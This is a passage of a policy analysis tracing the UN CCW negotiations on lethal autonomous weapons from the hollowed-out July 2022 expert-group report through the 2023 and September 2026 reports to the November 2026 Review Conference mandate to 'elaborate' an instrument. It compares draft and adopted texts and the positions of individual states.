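The group does not say how many states supported each option. This gives the last option the same standing as a binding instrument, which a majority of states wanted. The two-tier approach had wide support but has become one item on the list. The first option covers only instruments "under the framework of the CCW", so the idea of negotiating elsewhere does not appear.

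In paragraph 18 the group recalls that parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited right to choose their weapons. It adds that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should continue to guide its work. Russia had accepted the first statement in its own working paper, and the second is almost copied from the 2021 mandate.

Only one sentence from Damico's central conclusions survives nearly whole in the report. It is in paragraph 19, where the group recognises that every internationally wrongful act of a state, including acts that may involve autonomous weapons, entails that state's responsibility. The sentence comes from draft paragraph 20, although Iwamoto counts all of draft paragraphs 17 to 22 as deleted. The report omits Damico's next sentence, on the conduct of armed forces. It then adds that states must comply with IHL, as must the humans responsible for "the planning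 and conducting of attacks".

In paragraph 20, the group recommends that its work continue and that it "intensify the consideration of proposals". Under its 2022 mandate, the group only had to "consider" them. The word "intensify" was already in Damico's first draft, and on Thursday some states had read it as a step towards negotiations. The sentence does not require that reading, because the group would still elaborate "possible measures" by consensus.

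| Subject | Draft of 25 July | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | The CCW is "the" appropriate forum | Nothing |
| Prohibitions | Two kinds of weapon, from development to use | One option among five |
| Limits on weapons | Targets, duration, area, scale, risk and bias | Nothing |
| Human role | Good-faith judgement and control over the use of force | Humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL |
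| State responsibility | General rule, plus the conduct of armed forces | General rule only |
| Legal reviews | States must review new weapons | Nothing |
| Work in 2023 | "Intensify", number of days left blank | "Intensify", no number of days |

### What such a report is worth

The report creates no legal obligations, and its recommendations still needed the approval of the High Contracting Parties in November 2022. States must follow the rules in paragraphs 18 and 19 anyway, because those rules come from existing international law. The group limited its statement on state responsibility with the words "For the purposes of its work".

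But agreed wording is useful in later negotiations, because a delegation that has accepted a sentence once finds it harder to reject the next time. By Iwamoto's count, for example, eight of the twelve good practices on human-machine interaction in the US-led paper came from texts the GGE had already adopted. If Damico's conclusions had stayed in the report, supporters of a treaty could have used them in the same way, starting with a ban that covered development. After 29 July, supporters could cite the conclusions only as a chair's draft that the group had not accepted.

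Acheson called the result "another hollowed out report". Barbosa and Macedo disagree in *What Have the Recent UN Attempts to Regulate Lethal Autonomous Weapons Brought?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022). They consider the sentence on state responsibility the main breakthrough, since the group had traditionally concentrated on individual responsibility, and they think the July debate restored momentum. Their view has some support, since Russia had argued for individual responsibility on Monday but on Friday accepted a text that names the state.

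But "breakthrough" is too strong a word for a sentence that applies a general rule of international law to one more kind of weapon. Even the US-led group had included state responsibility in its paper. The sentence also does not settle the difficult case, in which a machine does something that nobody ordered or foresaw. Damico's sentence on the conduct of armed forces would have helped somewhat there, by attributing a soldier's acts and omissions with such a weapon to the state.

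Acheson's charge is largely right about autonomous weapons. The phrase "human control" appears nowhere in the report, and apart from references to the group's subject, everything in paragraphs 18 and 19 would be equally true of rifles. The report did keep a binding instrument among the options, and by adopting it by consensus, every party had now acknowledged that option. Because the group dropped the sentence about the forum, the 2019 wording, with "an", remained its most recent statement on that question.

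The practical gain was an agreed recommendation to continue the group's work, which the group had failed to produce in 2021. But the states could not agree on how many days to meet in 2023. Germany had proposed 20, with support from 14 other states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Russia insisted on ten, which Chile, Mexico and Pakistan were willing to accept. The group left the number to the November meeting, where Russia would have the same veto.

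## How states reacted and what the talks produced afterwards, 2022 to 2026

According to Boulanin, Chile, Mexico and the campaigners concluded after the July session that the CCW had reached a dead end on autonomous weapons, while France, India and the United States still called it the most appropriate forum. Boulanin also reports that many states and observers blamed the lack of progress on states, above all Russia, that were systematically reluctant, for political reasons, to let the CCW achieve anything on the subject. If they were right, another year of the same talks would probably achieve no more.

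### The argument over the forum

Stop Killer Robots made the strongest criticism, calling states that still insisted on the CCW "complicit in the deadlock". In *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely*, Moyes (2022) directed much of his criticism at Norway, the Netherlands and Germany. All three governments had made political commitments at home to act on autonomous weapons, but in his view their diplomats were "handcuffing themselves to less progressive partners". He also asked whether it was worth spending over $300,000 on meetings that could only agree that they had taken place. He doubted that Brazil would want to chair the group again, or that anyone else would.

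The main argument for keeping the talks in the CCW was that a treaty without the major military powers would bind few of the states that build the weapons. Several delegations repeated this argument in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the next Review Conference, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. India valued the CCW for bringing those powers together with a wider membership, and warned against parallel sets of rules. South Africa's support is more telling because the country wanted a mandate to negotiate and still cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere.

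But the CCW can't oblige anyone to join a protocol either. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, notes that 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026. The major powers take part in drafting at the CCW, which may make them more willing to join a protocol later, but also lets them prevent the others from finishing a text. That arrangement is reasonable only if the powers might eventually accept new limits.

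In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) declared Russia's "unwavering commitment" to the CCW. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 meeting, Russia called the CCW the best possible platform for discussing autonomous weapons and said that discussing them elsewhere would be counterproductive. It saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It considered human control important but wanted each state to choose the methods, and it wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussions.

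A state that opposes new rules benefits from a group that meets every year without negotiating them, partly because the meetings give other governments a reason not to start a treaty process elsewhere. Russia's conduct in 2022 therefore doesn't show that it wanted the talks to collapse.

### October and November 2022

In the autumn, states took the subject to two other UN bodies. The Human Rights Council adopted a resolution in October on the human rights implications of new military technologies. On 21 October, Austria read a joint statement on autonomous weapons for 70 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Boulanin notes that the signatories included states that had historically opposed new binding rules, such as the United States. They said they did not immediately intend to start a process outside the CCW. He still took the statement as a sign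 that even major military powers were willing to develop specific norms, a precondition for such a process.

The High Contracting Parties met in Geneva the following month. The list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* shows that they were still discussing the GGE's report on 17 November, when Russia and Germany both used their right of reply. They gave the group ten days of meetings in 2023, as Russia had demanded in July, although many had asked for twenty.

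### A fuller report in 2023

Damico chaired the group again in 2023, and that May it adopted a report with considerably more substance than the one from July 2022, so Moyes was wrong about the chair.

In the 2023 report, the group agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and that control over autonomous weapons is needed to uphold the law. It also agreed that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, and train operators properly. Damico had proposed similar limits in his July 2022 draft, but the group had deleted them. Ten months later it accepted them by consensus, with Russia taking part.

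This suggests that the consensus rule does not always produce an empty report. But the concession was modest. A ban on using weapons that cannot comply with existing law adds no new obligation, and "when necessary" lets each government decide when to apply the limits. The group also did not accept the broader rule in Damico's 2022 draft, which would have covered development and possession as well as use.

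The annual meeting of November 2023 gave the group a longer mandate. Its central task was to "formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", as later quoted by Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group from 2024. The group was to meet for ten days a year and finish as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025 (United Nations, 2025), but it needed 2026 as well.

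Under the 2022 mandate, the group had elaborated "possible measures". It now had to write down what an instrument might contain, but did not have to decide whether that instrument would be a treaty.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by a large majority. It has used its votes mainly to press the CCW's parties to act, rather than to replace the CCW. In resolution 80/57, two years later, it asked them to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

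### Observers and a meeting of 31 minutes

The procedural disputes continued. At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia objected to the participation of observers, and the parties ended up meeting informally, as they had in March 2022.

In 2025 the parties avoided the problem by keeping their annual meeting short. It lasted 31 minutes, according to the *CCW Report* published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the draft final report. The Ugandan president of the meeting said he had been nominated on the understanding that it would be shortened. The parties stated in their official report that the meeting had opened only to take the decisions needed to continue work in 2026, and that it set no precedent (United Nations, 2025).

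Despite these disputes, the expert group held all thirty of its scheduled days between 2024 and 2026, an improvement on 2022. The annual meeting suffered instead. That is where governments take decisions and can publicly question each other about the lack of them.

### The September 2026 report

In den Bosch had worked since 2024 from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement the next day, and even before the text was public, campaigners were criticising leading countries for stalling, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

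The group agreed for the first time on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. 日本時事新聞 summarises the text as saying that such a weapon combines a weapon with technological components and can identify, select and attack targets without intervention by an operator. The description excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. The United States said that agreement on this point had "long eluded us".

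The group also agreed on measures to ensure compliance with IHL:

- states should operate the weapons under responsible human command and control;
- they should suitably limit the scale, targets, duration and area of operations;
- people should be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible;
- states should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias.

Most of this list was already in Damico's draft of July 2022, and the group accepted the limits on targets, duration, area and scale in 2023. The 2026 report is more detailed, particularly on how control relates to human judgement.

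The outcome of Damico's proposal to ban weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or control is less clear. The ICRC said in a working paper, which 日本時事新聞 cites, that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final text. It considered that the group had confirmed general principles of IHL but failed to agree on the content of specific prohibitions and restrictions. France, however, told the preparatory meeting that the report contained clear prohibitions and confirmed the two-tier approach. These descriptions can both be accurate if the prohibitions only repeat what IHL already forbids.

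In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". At the same meeting, Austria said that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says it was those two countries that weakened the text. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account is not neutral, but Austria's complaint supports the part about late deletions.

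Even France, which was satisfied with the result, listed gaps: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, standards for testing, and how accountability would work in practice. The United States also wanted more work on modified systems and on how existing IHL applies. States therefore agreed fairly widely that the work was unfinished. Austria favoured negotiations for this reason, since in its view another mandate for discussion would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week. The United States instead wanted a mandate of several years to continue the work, with more meetings and specialised subgroups.

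### The proposals before the Review Conference

UN Secretary-General Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026. On 29 October 2026, the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a draft resolution asking the CCW's parties to negotiate an instrument. The United States, which had joined Austria's statement four years earlier, voted against the resolution, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained. The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni.

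Stop Killer Robots counted 68 states in favour of a treaty in December 2021 and 98 in the middle of the 2026 conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). These are a campaign's own counts, but Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swiss news report that also puts the number at nearly 100.

The proposals differed on the product, the deadline and the time available. 日本時事新聞 compares them with the final decision:

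| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
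| Adopted decision | Instrument, legal nature left open | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states answered that the remaining disagreements belonged in negotiations, not in another round of discussion. The American argument about revision has some force against a treaty with detailed technical rules, which could become outdated quickly, but much less against a short treaty that bans a few kinds of weapon and leaves the technical detail to guidelines.

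Some states had already considered what to do if the conference failed. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded governments that they had another procedural option if there was no consensus on a mandate. Panama told the preparatory meeting that it would be interesting to explore Article 8 of the convention, under which any party can propose a protocol. If the parties only renewed the old mandate, Panama wanted to cut the GGE's meetings to at most five days a year.

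### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

On the first day of the conference, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over when the EU and other observers could speak. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. It also could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, 日本時事新聞 reports. Delegations still discussed a mandate, much of the time in closed meetings.

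Løvold gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed on. It also included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

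On Friday afternoon the text on the screen referred to a "framework protocol", a term that, according to Løvold, nobody really understood. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that evening that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal and that Russia was among the states slowing the talks. Over the following hours, supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol, and then the presumption that the talks would lead to a treaty.

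At about 2:00 on Saturday the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Negotiators emerged with the compromise at 4:30, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

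The private talks and late deletions closely resemble those of 29 July 2022, but this time the United States had its own reasons to resist. It had proposed a non-binding document, and the Swiss report that Ziegler reproduces lists it among the opponents of a negotiating mandate. Løvold attributes the last objections to Russia alone, so the United States may not have had to decide whether to block the 2:00 version, and it is unclear whether it would have.

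### What the conference adopted

Accounts of the result differ. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press dispatch, calls it a softened agreement to extend discussions for two years. NPR says countries agreed to start discussing options. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, announced a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and called this "a significant step forward".

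日本時事新聞 has summarised the text that UNODA posted as adopted, and the Swiss description of the task is closest to that summary. The conference endorsed the elements of September 2026. The GGE must now use them to produce the instrument, by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to set out which rules of IHL apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. In its report to the 2028 annual meeting, it is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

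This mandate is stronger than those of 2021 and 2023. The group's task was to work on possible measures in 2021, elements of an instrument in 2023, and now an instrument itself. The mandate is also very close to Pecsteen's proposal of November 2021 to "negotiate an instrument", although five years later it still does not include the word "negotiate".

A group told to "elaborate" an instrument rather than "negotiate" one can still argue over articles as a negotiating conference does. The difference matters more after the drafting, when both the group's recommendation on legal form and the parties' decision on it require consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore accept the whole text in 2028 and still refuse to make it binding.

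The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but also a glass half full or half empty. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations sent a strong signal. Løvold concluded, as Stop Killer Robots had in August 2022, that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. No group of states has yet opened negotiations outside the CCW. The GGE is due to meet again on 1 March 2027 and has ten days of meetings that year.
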